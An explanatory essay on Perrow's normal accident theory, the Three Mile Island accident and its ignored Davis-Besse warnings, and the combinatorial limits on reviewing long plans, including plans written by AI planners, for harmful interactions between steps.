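# Normal accident theory and the limits of reviewing complex plans for interaction failures

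## What is a normal accident?

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organizations, explains why some technologies have serious accidents that nobody who designed, ran or inspected them foresaw. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident, however good the design and the staff, if the parts of a system can affect one another in hidden ways and trouble in one part spreads faster than people can react. Perrow had reactors, chemical plants and aircraft in mind, but the steps of a long plan are also parts of a system, and somebody usually has to approve the plan before anyone has seen the steps work together. A person reviewing a plan written by an AI system is in much the same position as a safety inspector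 at a plant that has never run.

### Where the theory came from

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate Three Mile Island. He was already using the phrase "normal accident" in 1979, when he wrote a background paper for the commission that the *Charles Perrow CV* lists as "TMI--A Normal Accident". In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he publicly disputed the reactor manufacturer's claim that the accident happened because operators failed to follow procedure. He presented the full theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote because he had found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science.

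The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters in the 1970s. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) credits him with finding that ignored warnings nearly always precede them. Turner saw disasters as failures of foresight, which somebody could in principle have prevented. Perrow's claim is stronger. As Downer reads him, nobody can tell beforehand, even in principle, which faults will combine in a normal accident, because they look exactly like the countless stuck valves and blown fuses that every working system tolerates.

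### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow also called a normal accident a system accident, meaning one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The failures can be small. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) counted four at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The 1981 article uses mock arithmetic to show that the combined harm can far exceed the sum of the separate harms. In such a system, minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand.

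In a component failure accident, one failure leads to others along an expected path. Downer's example is an electrical surge that damages an airliner's wiring. These accidents are far more common than system accidents, and Perrow thought people could prevent them. He thought they persisted because of pressure to produce, investigations that blame the operator and look no further, and arrangements that leave the public to pay for the damage.

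Perrow allowed in 1981 that a single fault could set off a normal accident if the events that followed were unexpected. One case in his book seems to fit this description, and Wallace and Briggle retell it in their encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Normal Accidents*. Texaco was drilling for oil in a few feet of water in Lake Peigneur, Louisiana, above a salt mine that another company was working. The drill broke into the mine, and the lake drained into the hole, taking barges, a tug and 65 acres of a botanical garden with it. The canal to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards. Within seven hours the lake was gone, though nobody died. The people running the rig and the mine did not understand how their operations affected each other, and afterwards each company blamed the other.

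Parts that all work as intended can also interact unsafely, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The broader term "interaction failure" is therefore useful. It means harm from a combination of parts or steps that are each harmless or manageable alone. System accidents are the kind of interaction failure that Perrow studied.

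People often apply Perrow's category too broadly. In a pure system accident, no one does anything seriously wrong. Wallace and Briggle cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as largely confirming his analysis. But Perrow wrote in 2001 that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case.

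Perrow admitted that "normal" was an odd term. In a passage from his 1984 book, reproduced in Word Spy's *normal accident*, he explained that, given the system's characteristics, "multiple and unexpected interactions of failures are inevitable". So "normal" means inherent in the system, regardless of how often the accident happens. Ohio University's *Book Review* quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In 1981 he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. By 2001 he was calling them quite rare, since everything has to come together in just the right way. Without a stated rate, the claim that such accidents are inevitable is hard to check against experience.

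### Complexity and coupling

Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that people cannot see or quickly understand. In a complex system, the parts sit close together, one component serves several others, subsystems feed into each other, controls affect one another, and feedback loops carry effects back to where they began. Operators often learn the state of the system only indirectly. At Three Mile Island, for example, a light showed that a signal had gone to a valve, and the staff took this to mean the valve was shut. In what Perrow called a linear system, the parts stand apart, each connection and control has a single purpose, and people can observe the system's state directly.

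A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of its process to warm an earlier or later stage. This saves fuel, but it also lets a fault in one stage spread to another where nobody would look for it. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle will not combine in a surprising way with a breakdown near the end.

The second property is tight coupling, which Perrow defined in the book as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait. There is one way to reach the goal, with few spare supplies, equipment or staff. One measure of coupling is time. In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while two designs from other firms allowed 15 and 30 minutes.

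Designers have to build every buffer and backup into a tightly coupled system on purpose, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can also improvise by delaying a step, changing the order, or borrowing a part. This difference seems the most important item on Perrow's list for anyone reviewing a design, because buffers and backups planned in advance cover only the trouble that the designers imagined.

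Perrow did not at first distinguish tight coupling from interactive complexity. His 1981 article uses "tightly coupled" as a synonym for "highly interactive". In the book he treated the two as independent and plotted them against each other in a four-cell chart, with a range of industries and organizations in each cell. Dulac and colleagues still hold that tight coupling leads to complexity.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
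|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

The dam best justifies using two dimensions instead of one. When part of a dam gives way, engineers understand what is happening but cannot isolate the failure, which brings down the next part. This is a component failure accident, possibly a terrible one. A university's parts interact in many unplanned ways, but these surprises do little harm because the university can replace an absent teacher, reverse a mistaken decision or let a student take courses in another order. Perrow thought that a university values such surprises. The assembly line has neither problem. Of these four, only the nuclear plant has both surprises and too little time to work them out.

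A system's place on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft apart, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow also revised his view of how far tight coupling extends. In the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) treated the year-2000 computer bug as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time, but after extensive repairs, the failures that did occur stayed isolated. He concluded in 2001 that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as one plant or one aircraft, and that the connections between such systems may be looser than he and others had supposed.

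### What Perrow wanted done

Perrow thought a technology should be condemned only if it combined complexity and tight coupling with catastrophic potential, meaning it could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He concluded that society should abandon such systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. In the book, he argued that nuclear power should be abandoned, while marine transport needs heavy modification but can be reasonably safe.

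Loosening the coupling is usually called decoupling. It means adding slack, separation or reversibility so that a fault in one part doesn't spread to others. Perrow's plainest example is the pool of spent fuel on top of some reactors, since he saw no engineering need to put it there. Decoupling often costs money. Perrow noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

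At 81, Perrow told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be safer than he had once thought, and that global warming now frightened him more. But Perrow (2011), writing after the Fukushima disaster, still held that normal accidents would inevitably occur in complex, tightly coupled systems despite the best attempts to prevent them.

Dulac and colleagues accept that the two properties raise the risk but call the conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning a duplicate part, check or person that catches or replaces one that fails. Redundancy adds complexity, but removing a hazard or simplifying a design does not, and they say it usually works better and costs less. This is a good objection to Perrow's claim that normal accidents are inevitable, but a weaker one to his policy recommendations, since he also asked for simpler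 and looser designs.

Another group of researchers, centered at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organizations, including aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system, run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations and credited their record to training, learning from near misses, shared safety goals, and backups.

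### Plans, approvals and what a reviewer can confirm

Perrow and his critics wrote about machines and the organizations that run them, so applying the argument to plans requires a few definitions. An AI planner is an AI system that turns a goal into a sequence of steps, which it or others then carry out. The plan consists of those steps and the order, timing and resources they depend on. An approval is the decision that lets the plan start. The reviewer examines the plan before that decision and may be a person, a committee or another AI system.

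Suppose an AI planner has to move a hospital's records to new servers. One step pauses the nightly backups to speed up the copying. Another, a routine cleanup, deletes any backup more than seven days old. Each step is harmless alone, but if the copying takes nine days, the hospital ends up with no backups while its records are still being moved.

A flaw that someone can trace or reproduce is usually easy to check, even for a reviewer who would never have found it. A reviewer who sees those two steps side by side can confirm the flaw in a minute by reading two lines and counting days. The cause of a real accident is harder to confirm. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B in the wreckage blame A and B, without looking at the plants that had both and ran safely.

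To certify that the plan contains no such flaw, a reviewer would have to rule out every combination of steps, delays and outside conditions that could do harm, including those nobody has thought to describe. Perrow wrote in 1981 that nuclear operators trained only for the accidents designers had anticipated because the number of possible accidents with multiple causes is "nearly limitless".

Inspectors of physical plants have the same difficulty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, inspected a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia and declared it very safe. Shortly afterwards the plant released toxic gas, and hospitals treated about 100 people. The agency went back, found an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow uses the story to illustrate hindsight, and it does not show whether the first inspection was too lenient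 or the second too severe. Either way, the first inspection was weak evidence that the plant was safe.

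## Could anyone have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island?

The investigators at Three Mile Island collected enough testimony to test Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Nobody predicted that particular sequence of faults at that plant. But a year or more beforehand, engineers at two organizations had described in writing how a leak of this kind would lead operators to cut back water that the reactor needed. Perrow and his critics disagree about whether that counts as foreseeing the accident, and about whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to act on it.

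### The first two and a half hours

The reactor, Unit 2 at the plant, had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half water and half steam, was connected to the primary loop. Its steam absorbed shocks and let the operators control the pressure. If the tank filled with water, which operators called "going solid", there was no steam to absorb a shock from a pump or valve, and the pipes could break. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer let coolant out when the pressure rose too high. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer.

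At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, with the reactor near full power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The probable cause was a false signal, set off when perhaps a cup of water leaked in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The turbine shut down, and the steam generators began to boil dry.

Backup pumps started within seconds but delivered no water, because workers had shut valves on the backup lines during maintenance two days earlier and left them shut. A repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of the two lights that might have shown that the valves were closed. An operator checked that the pumps were running, and eight minutes passed before anyone found the closed valves.

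With so little heat leaving the primary loop, its pressure rose, and after about three seconds the relief valve opened, as it should. A few seconds later the reactor shut itself down, which ended the chain reaction, but the fuel goes on giving off heat for days and still needs cooling. By 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the control system to signal the relief valve to close. The valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the staff to think it was shut. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* reports that the valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant.

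After about two minutes the low pressure set off high-pressure injection, an emergency system that forces cold water into the primary loop. The instruments then seemed to contradict one another, because the pressure was low, as it would be in a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was climbing. Both readings were right. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved toward it, and steam forming around the core pushed more water the same way. The operators took the high level to mean that the loop held plenty of water. Their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer "go solid", or fill completely with water, and within minutes they cut the injection back. Perrow wrote that this was, by all accounts, the most significant error of the accident.

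Other readings might have corrected the operators. The staff could normally check the relief valve for leaks at its drain pipe, but the valve had leaked for weeks, so they could not rely on that check. The operators read one temperature from a display as 230 degrees. About an hour later, a computer printout gave 285, a reading that would have led them to act differently. Perrow suspected that they misread the display because a higher number did not fit their working explanation. The printer jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half behind. So many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off.

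A little over two hours in, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and the staff shut a second valve on the same line. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits this newcomer with the insight that kept the whole core from melting, though over half of it did melt. People at the plant were slow to accept how bad things were. One supervisor believed on the first morning that the core was seriously damaged but didn't tell anyone else there. Others reached that conclusion a day or two later, and some company officials only the following week.

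The newcomer had the same instruments as everyone else, but he had not spent two hours fitting their readings to a theory. According to the Ohio University review, operators choose a tentative explanation, forget that it was tentative, and then treat later contradictions as mysteries instead of clues. So people in the control room who had already committed to an answer found the accident hard to understand for a while. That matches Perrow's definition, which requires only that the interaction be incomprehensible "for some critical period of time", but it does not tell us whether anyone could have seen the accident coming.

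### Four failures, three of them familiar

Perrow considered this a system accident because of four failures within the first 13 seconds: the stopped feedwater pumps, the shut backup valves, the stuck relief valve and its misleading indicator. None of them would have mattered much alone. If the feedwater pumps stop and the backup lines are open, the backup pumps take over. Shut backup valves do no harm while the main pumps run. Operators who know that a relief valve has stuck can shut the second valve on its line, and a misleading indicator causes no confusion when the valve works properly.

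The testimony Perrow collected in 1981 shows that the first three failures were ordinary. One operator said the plant had already shut down twice in connection with the purification equipment. Another knew of about five valves that staff had found in the wrong position during the unit's short history. With one or two thousand valves in the plant, people expected to find a few out of place. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once at Unit 2.

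The fourth failure grew out of that last one. Before the valve failed at Unit 2, operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The plant then installed a cheap indicator that showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve. People had responded to a warning, and their response became part of the accident. This seems to me the most persuasive detail in Perrow's favor, because reformers usually assume that heeding a warning makes a plant safer.

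But the count of four was chosen in hindsight. Perrow's 1981 article lists many other faults from the same period, including a burst disc on a waste tank that operators were bypassing, a faulty tank gauge, and a backup reactor cooling system that leaked so badly the staff did not dare use it. He also reports that the shut backup valves, though the most blatant mistake, were said not to be an important cause. Without them, the accident closely resembles an earlier event in Ohio, with a stuck relief valve, a control panel that did not show that the valve was stuck, and operators who cut back injection because the pressurizer was filling.

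### The warning from Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure in the core fell, and the operators cut back high-pressure injection. The plant was running at only about nine percent of capacity, and the operators soon found and bypassed the faulty valve, before there was any damage to the core.

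Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. He gave a seminar on the operators' mistake and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this kind of equipment. His superior, an engineer named Dunn, circulated the memo. As Perrow tells it, one colleague misunderstood the point and dismissed it in his reply. Dunn persisted, and the question eventually went to the division that dealt with customers.

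The memo went to customer service, which reviewed anything that might interrupt service, because a solid pressurizer can keep a plant out of service for a long time. The engineers were worried about something far worse, a damaged or melted core. Karrasch, the manager who received the memo, said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later, an engineer met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something to the effect that it was okay, no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer wondered whether he meant that there was no problem with going solid or no problem with uncovering the core, but let the matter drop. After Three Mile Island, the company quickly sent the warning to every plant with the equipment.

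The company's training department had assured the engineers that operators already had instructions not to cut back injection when the reactor was losing coolant. But those instructions could not help operators who did not know they were losing coolant. The operators had one rule about leaks and another about the pressurizer, and the two conflicted when the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. A reviewer who read each rule separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

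A second warning came from outside the company. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power utility, was considering a reactor much like those at Three Mile Island, and one of its engineers, Michelson, wrote a long memo raising several concerns. One was that a leak could make the pressurizer level rise while pressure in the core fell. Operators who feared going solid might then cut back injection, and the core could be damaged within minutes. Perrow called this description "remarkably prescient".

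The memo went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US nuclear safety regulator, in November 1977. Its staff acknowledged that they understood the problem but did not tell anyone else. Babcock & Wilcox received the memo in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered all these matters.

### Hopkins's case that this was a failure of management

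The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argued that it was not. Perrow held that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons. Hopkins argued that an older explanation, which traces major accidents to failures of management, especially in passing on information, also accounts for Three Mile Island. Turner had found something similar in other disasters. Hopkins also has general objections to the theory, but his argument about this accident matters because Perrow drew the theory from Three Mile Island.

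The Davis-Besse record is the best evidence for Hopkins. Perrow himself wrote that the particular trigger of a normal accident matters relatively little compared with the interaction. If so, preventing the accident required someone to know that a leak at the top of the pressurizer makes a dangerously low water level look high, and to tell the operators. No one had to predict a cup of leaked water or a pair of shut valves. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox knew about the misleading water level and spent months trying to get a warning to operators.

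*Accidents, Normal* is less convincing on this point than Perrow's earlier article. In the later piece, he says that the plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading information. That may be true of the original designers. But by the spring of 1978, the company that sold the reactor had both Michelson's description of the effect and its own engineer's account of a case where it had happened.

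Another remedy did not depend on operators reading anything. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox, following discussions with the regulator, set its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them less dependent on the relief valve. The original arrangement avoided expensive downtime by letting the reactor keep running through a turbine shutdown. Perrow had a separate category, "calculated risk" accidents, for those that happen because somebody accepts a known danger to save money. He admitted that the category was messy and did not put Three Mile Island in it. The accident looks like a reasonable candidate, given at least a dozen earlier failures of the relief valve and a commercial reason for relying on it.

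Hopkins's reading does not shift the blame back to the control room operators. Babcock & Wilcox did blame them. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, blamed everyone, but it blamed the operators most, as Perrow reads its report. Consultants who studied the accident for the regulator concluded instead that the operators' errors came from the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Hopkins and Perrow can both accept that conclusion, but they disagree about whether managers could have fixed those problems in time.

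### Perrow's answer: warnings look like warnings only afterwards

Perrow knew about Davis-Besse and Michelson when he called the accident unpreventable, and his own 1981 article contains most of the public information about them. He first points to the number of warnings. Dials give false readings and breakers trip for no reason, and operators who shut down for every one of them would never run the plant. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analyzing them. After an accident, investigators know which reading mattered and go back to find it. Babcock & Wilcox's log of the accident, accurate to a tenth of a second, identifies the significant readings, but the operators had no such log.

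The same bias affects how investigators judge people. They blame an operator who breaks a rule on the day of an accident, but when an operator breaks the same rule without causing trouble, there is no inquiry and nobody learns that the rule was wrong.

The Kemeny Commission treated the handling of Dunn's memo as a failure of communication. Karrasch told the commission that communication had not failed and that the matter had been a low priority. His office was busy with urgent work, some of it required by the regulator's new safety standards. Perrow agreed with Karrasch. On this view, everyone at the company did their job properly, and the priority was wrong only in retrospect.

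Perrow's argument is convincing about the control room but much weaker about the two memos. Michelson and Dunn had both identified this danger before the accident, and Dunn thought it serious enough to pursue for months against a reluctant company. To show that Dunn's memo was indistinguishable from noise, Perrow would need to know how many other engineers at Babcock & Wilcox were pressing equally specific warnings that came to nothing. He gives the number of event reports that reached the regulator but no figure for such warnings. Hopkins's side needs the same figure, because Karrasch's priorities were understandable if there were hundreds of these warnings but not if there were three.

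Perrow has a better reply, which does not depend on noise. The memo moved slowly partly because people who knew the equipment thought it might be wrong. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox, and at least one at the regulator, shared the operators' fear of a solid pressurizer and believed that leaving injection on in such a case would cause one. After the accident the experts changed their minds and issued new instructions in favor of leaving it on. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, which proved dangerous, and the experts revised them back toward the old version. A member of the commission also noted that operators must decide whether to cut back injection before they can know that doing so is wrong, and the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who was testifying agreed.

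So the company had one side of an unsettled technical disagreement, not a correct instruction that it forgot to send. That excuses it for not rewriting the rule at once, but not for leaving the question to a conversation at the water cooler. Even without a new rule, a plain description of what happened at Davis-Besse would have given the crew at Three Mile Island a reason to suspect a stuck relief valve when the pressurizer filled and the pressure dropped. The supervisor who arrived two hours later suspected it without that help. Perrow fairly asks whether the crew would have remembered one bulletin among many, a year later and with alarms going off. I doubt that every crew would have, but some probably would.

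Perrow also had a structural explanation for why the warnings stopped where they did. He argued that a single plant is tightly coupled, but the industry around it is loosely coupled. Utilities, manufacturers, laboratories and the regulator each attend to their own business, and trouble in one place rarely disturbs the others unless it is large and public. This protects each of them from a flood of other people's problems, but it also muffles warnings. Perrow was not sure that tighter links would help, because directly connecting some seventy plants and a dozen institutions would overwhelm them all with signals. His account is a good explanation of how the industry's arrangements for sharing information failed, but it does not show that the reactor's complexity made the accident unavoidable.

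### What a reviewer could have known, and what the industry knew

The claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident lumps together several pieces of knowledge that belonged to different people.

| Before March 28, 1979 | Who knew | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve can stick open | Staff at Unit 2 and at other plants | Unit 2 got an indicator that showed only the signal |
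| Staff sometimes leave valves in the wrong position | Operators at Unit 2 | Accepted it as normal in a plant with so many valves |
| A leak can fill the pressurizer while the core loses water | Michelson, Dunn and his colleagues, and staff at the regulator | Wrote memos, none of which reached the operators as a warning |
| All of these would coincide at Unit 2 | Nobody | Nothing |

Even a perfect review of the reactor's design before the plant opened could not have revealed the state of the plant on the morning it failed. Maintenance workers shut the valves two days before the accident, the relief valve had begun leaking only weeks before, and the indicator was added after a valve had already failed once at the unit.

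The third row is different because a reviewer did find that interaction. Michelson, who worked for a possible buyer of a similar reactor, identified the danger by analysis, without an accident to prompt him. The facts he needed were available to anyone: the core had no water gauge, operators relied on the pressurizer level instead, and they feared a full pressurizer. Careful reviewers could therefore find the interaction that did the damage, though they could not predict when or how the leak would start.

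Michelson raised this concern among several others, and a reader in early 1978 had no obvious reason to choose it over the rest. Dunn's memo gave one. From April 1978, Babcock & Wilcox held both the argument by Michelson, an outside engineer, that operators would cut back injection during this kind of leak and the report by Dunn, its own engineer, that operators at Davis-Besse had done so. Perrow mentions nobody at the company who connected the two, but anyone who read both memos could have noticed, almost a year before the accident, that two people had reached the same worry by different routes.

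## Why can careful review miss an interaction between steps?

Michelson found the interaction behind the Three Mile Island accident by analysis alone, for one type of reactor. Perrow's argument implies that no reviewer, however careful, can do the same for every dangerous interaction in a complex system. It has four premises:

1. Every part of a system can fail.
2. Failures can combine to do harm that none of them would do alone, and the combination can defeat the safeguards.
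3. There are more possible combinations than anyone can examine.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the harm spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

If all four hold, some harmful combinations will get past any review, and some of those will cause damage before anyone can stop them. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* contains three of these premises, unnumbered but in nearly this order. The claim about the number of combinations is mostly implicit there, but Downer states explicitly that millions of interacting parts allow billions of unexpected interactions, so some billion-to-one coincidences are almost inevitable.

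The argument depends on every premise, so if an engineer shows that any one of them is false for a particular system, the argument doesn't apply to that system. Critics dispute different premises, and some of their objections are much more useful to a reviewer than others.

### Failing parts, meeting failures and lifeboats

Perrow (2011) wrote after Fukushima that there will always be failures of design, components and procedures, as well as operator errors and unexpected conditions in the environment. Even small failure rates add up over many steps. If each step of a plan goes wrong once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a 40-step plan will have at least one faulty step in about 4 percent of its runs, and a 1,000-step plan in about 63 percent.

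Better parts help only a little. Downer grants that engineers could design a near-perfect safety valve for ten million dollars, but they could not treat every component that way. Dulac and colleagues would rather remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Similarly, deleting a step from a plan removes the ways that step could fail, and a reviewer can often ask for this without understanding everything the step might interact with.

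In his 1984 book, Perrow uses an everyday example to show how failures combine. Someone has a job interview, but a coffeepot left on the stove has cracked. Making coffee another way takes time, and in the rush the person locks the keys inside. A friend has the spare key, the neighbor's car has a broken generator, and a labor dispute has stopped the buses, which has also left no taxis available. Each problem would normally be a nuisance with an obvious backup, but here every backup is unavailable.

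Most failures do not combine like this. The year-2000 failures that Perrow described, for example, stayed isolated. In a later essay on *Normal Accidents*, he contrasted systems built for efficiency and speed with modular networks, which are equally complex but allow for some parts to fail. So the objection that failures need not combine came partly from Perrow. How readily they combine depends on the system's design, and designers can choose a different one.

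The objection about recovery time is the most practical. Dulac and colleagues point out that nobody has to predict every way a ship might sink in order to provide lifeboats. This holds even if the other three premises are true, since passengers can survive even when parts fail and combine in more ways than anyone can count. In the hospital example, the lifeboat would be a copy of the records that no step of the plan can affect. A reviewer who insists on that copy doesn't need to notice that one step pauses the backups while another deletes the old ones. But lifeboats take time to launch. If the harm is immediate or irreversible, a remedy that starts after the accident comes too late, and the reviewer still has to look for the combination in advance.

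### Counting the combinations

A plan of n steps contains n! / (k!(n − k)!) different groups of k steps. For pairs this is n(n − 1)/2, so a 40-step plan has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The number of larger groups, such as triples, grows much faster as steps are added.

| Length of plan | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 |
| 1,000 steps | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 41 billion |

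A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination in the 40-step plan would need 13 hours for the pairs and about 165 hours, or four working weeks, for the triples. The quadruples would take another nine months. For the 1,000-step plan, the pairs would take more than four years of full-time work, and the triples almost 1,400 years. These figures are too low, because they allow for only one outcome per step. If a step can finish on time, finish late or fail, each triple has 27 possible combinations of outcomes, which makes 266,760 for the 40-step plan.

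The size of the pile matters only if something in it is harmful. Let p be the chance that any one combination is harmful, and N the number of combinations. A single combination is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the combinations are independent, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million for triples, the 40-step plan, with N = 9,880, has about a 1 percent chance of containing a harmful triple. The chance passes one half at 162 steps. The 1,000-step plan would contain about 166 harmful triples on average, and the chance that it contains none is negligible.

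The one-in-a-million value of p and the assumption of independence are both illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. With p at one in a billion, the chance for the 1,000-step plan drops from near certainty to about 15 percent. With p at one in ten thousand, the chance for the 40-step plan rises from 1 percent to 63 percent. The formula cannot be used to show that a particular plan is dangerous without an estimate of p, but it is useful for showing how quickly the number of triples to check grows with length. The 1,000-step plan is 25 times as long as the 40-step plan but has almost 17,000 times as many triples, so a reviewer who copes well with short plans has little reason to expect to cope with long ones.

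There is also reason to think p is small when the combination has to include several unlikely conditions. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because the other conditions for a disaster on that scale were missing. These include the right wind, people living nearby and no warning.

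Independence is the less realistic of the two assumptions. The labor dispute in Perrow's story removed the buses and the taxis together. In a plan, a step that deletes backups is probably part of many harmful combinations, while a step that sends a status email is part of hardly any. For the same average p, this clustering makes a plan more likely to contain no harmful triple, but also more likely to contain several if it contains any.

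Clustering helps a reviewer who starts from the harm instead of the steps. The reviewer of the hospital plan can ask what would leave the hospital without a copy of its records, then look only at the steps that make, move or delete copies. If there are six such steps, the reviewer has 20 triples to check, compared with 9,880 for all 40 steps. Dulac and colleagues argue more generally that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but can prevent whole classes of accident by analyzing its hazards thoroughly.

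This is a good way to reduce the raw count, and competent reviewers already work this way. But it depends on knowing which steps bear on the hazard, and hidden connections are what make a system complex in Perrow's sense. Few people would have listed a repair tag among the things that affect reactor cooling.

### How many conditions real software failures needed

The best evidence against the premise about numbers comes from software. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying how many inputs or settings had to take particular values at the same time before a program failed. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example involving two, in which a failure occurred when someone set the altitude adjustment to zero meters and the flow to less than 2.2 liters per minute.

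*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a large scientific data system under development at NASA and compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) added network software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by the stated number of variables or fewer.

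| Software | 1 variable | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

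No failure in any of the six groups needed more than six variables to trigger it. Kuhn and colleagues also looked at 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One variable was enough for 93 percent of them, and none needed more than three. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page last updated in 2024, still gives the rule that all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors.

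Even with a limit of six, a plan is hard to review by reading, because 40 steps form more than 3.8 million groups of six. The limit helps testers because one test covers many combinations at once, while a person reading a plan one triple at a time has to check each triple separately. NIST gives the example of a panel of 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. Each setting tests one combination of positions for each of the 5,984 triples of switches, so 33 well-chosen tests cover every combination of positions for every three switches, and 85 tests do the same for every four. The number of tests needed rises steeply with the size of the combination, but only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

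Testers can do something similar with the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues calculated in 2010 that 32 runs can put any three of 40 events in every possible order, and that 198 runs can do the same for any four. In one real system they describe, people had to start a laptop, open a program, run a scan and connect five devices. There were about 7,000 sensible orders, and the testers covered the ones they cared about in 19 runs. The method, called combinatorial testing, still requires someone to know the right result of each run and to reduce variables with a huge range to a few representative values.

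It is uncertain how far the limit of six extends beyond these datasets. Kuhn and colleagues called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and the others may include more complex failures. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance module. However, some browser and server reports were ambiguous, and the researchers counted cautiously, so a few of the failures listed at five or six conditions may have needed fewer.

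A more serious problem is that somebody had to notice and diagnose every natural failure in the table. An error that needs nine conditions might stay in a program for years without anyone reporting it clearly enough to be counted. Kuhn suggested in 2012 that heavy use removes the easy faults and leaves the ones that need more variables. This is consistent with network software, which has hundreds of millions of users, having the fewest single-variable failures. But in the 2004 paper, failures in medical devices already on the market were easier to trigger than those in systems still under development, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds.

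The 2004 paper also notes that testing every small combination is as good as testing everything only if the software's behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events. This condition matters a great deal for plans, because a plan is a sequence of events. The paper mentions the Mars Pathfinder, whose critical processes locked up after a complicated series of events. Some famous failures have simpler causes, such as the zero in one database field that crashed the network of the USS Yorktown and disabled the ship.

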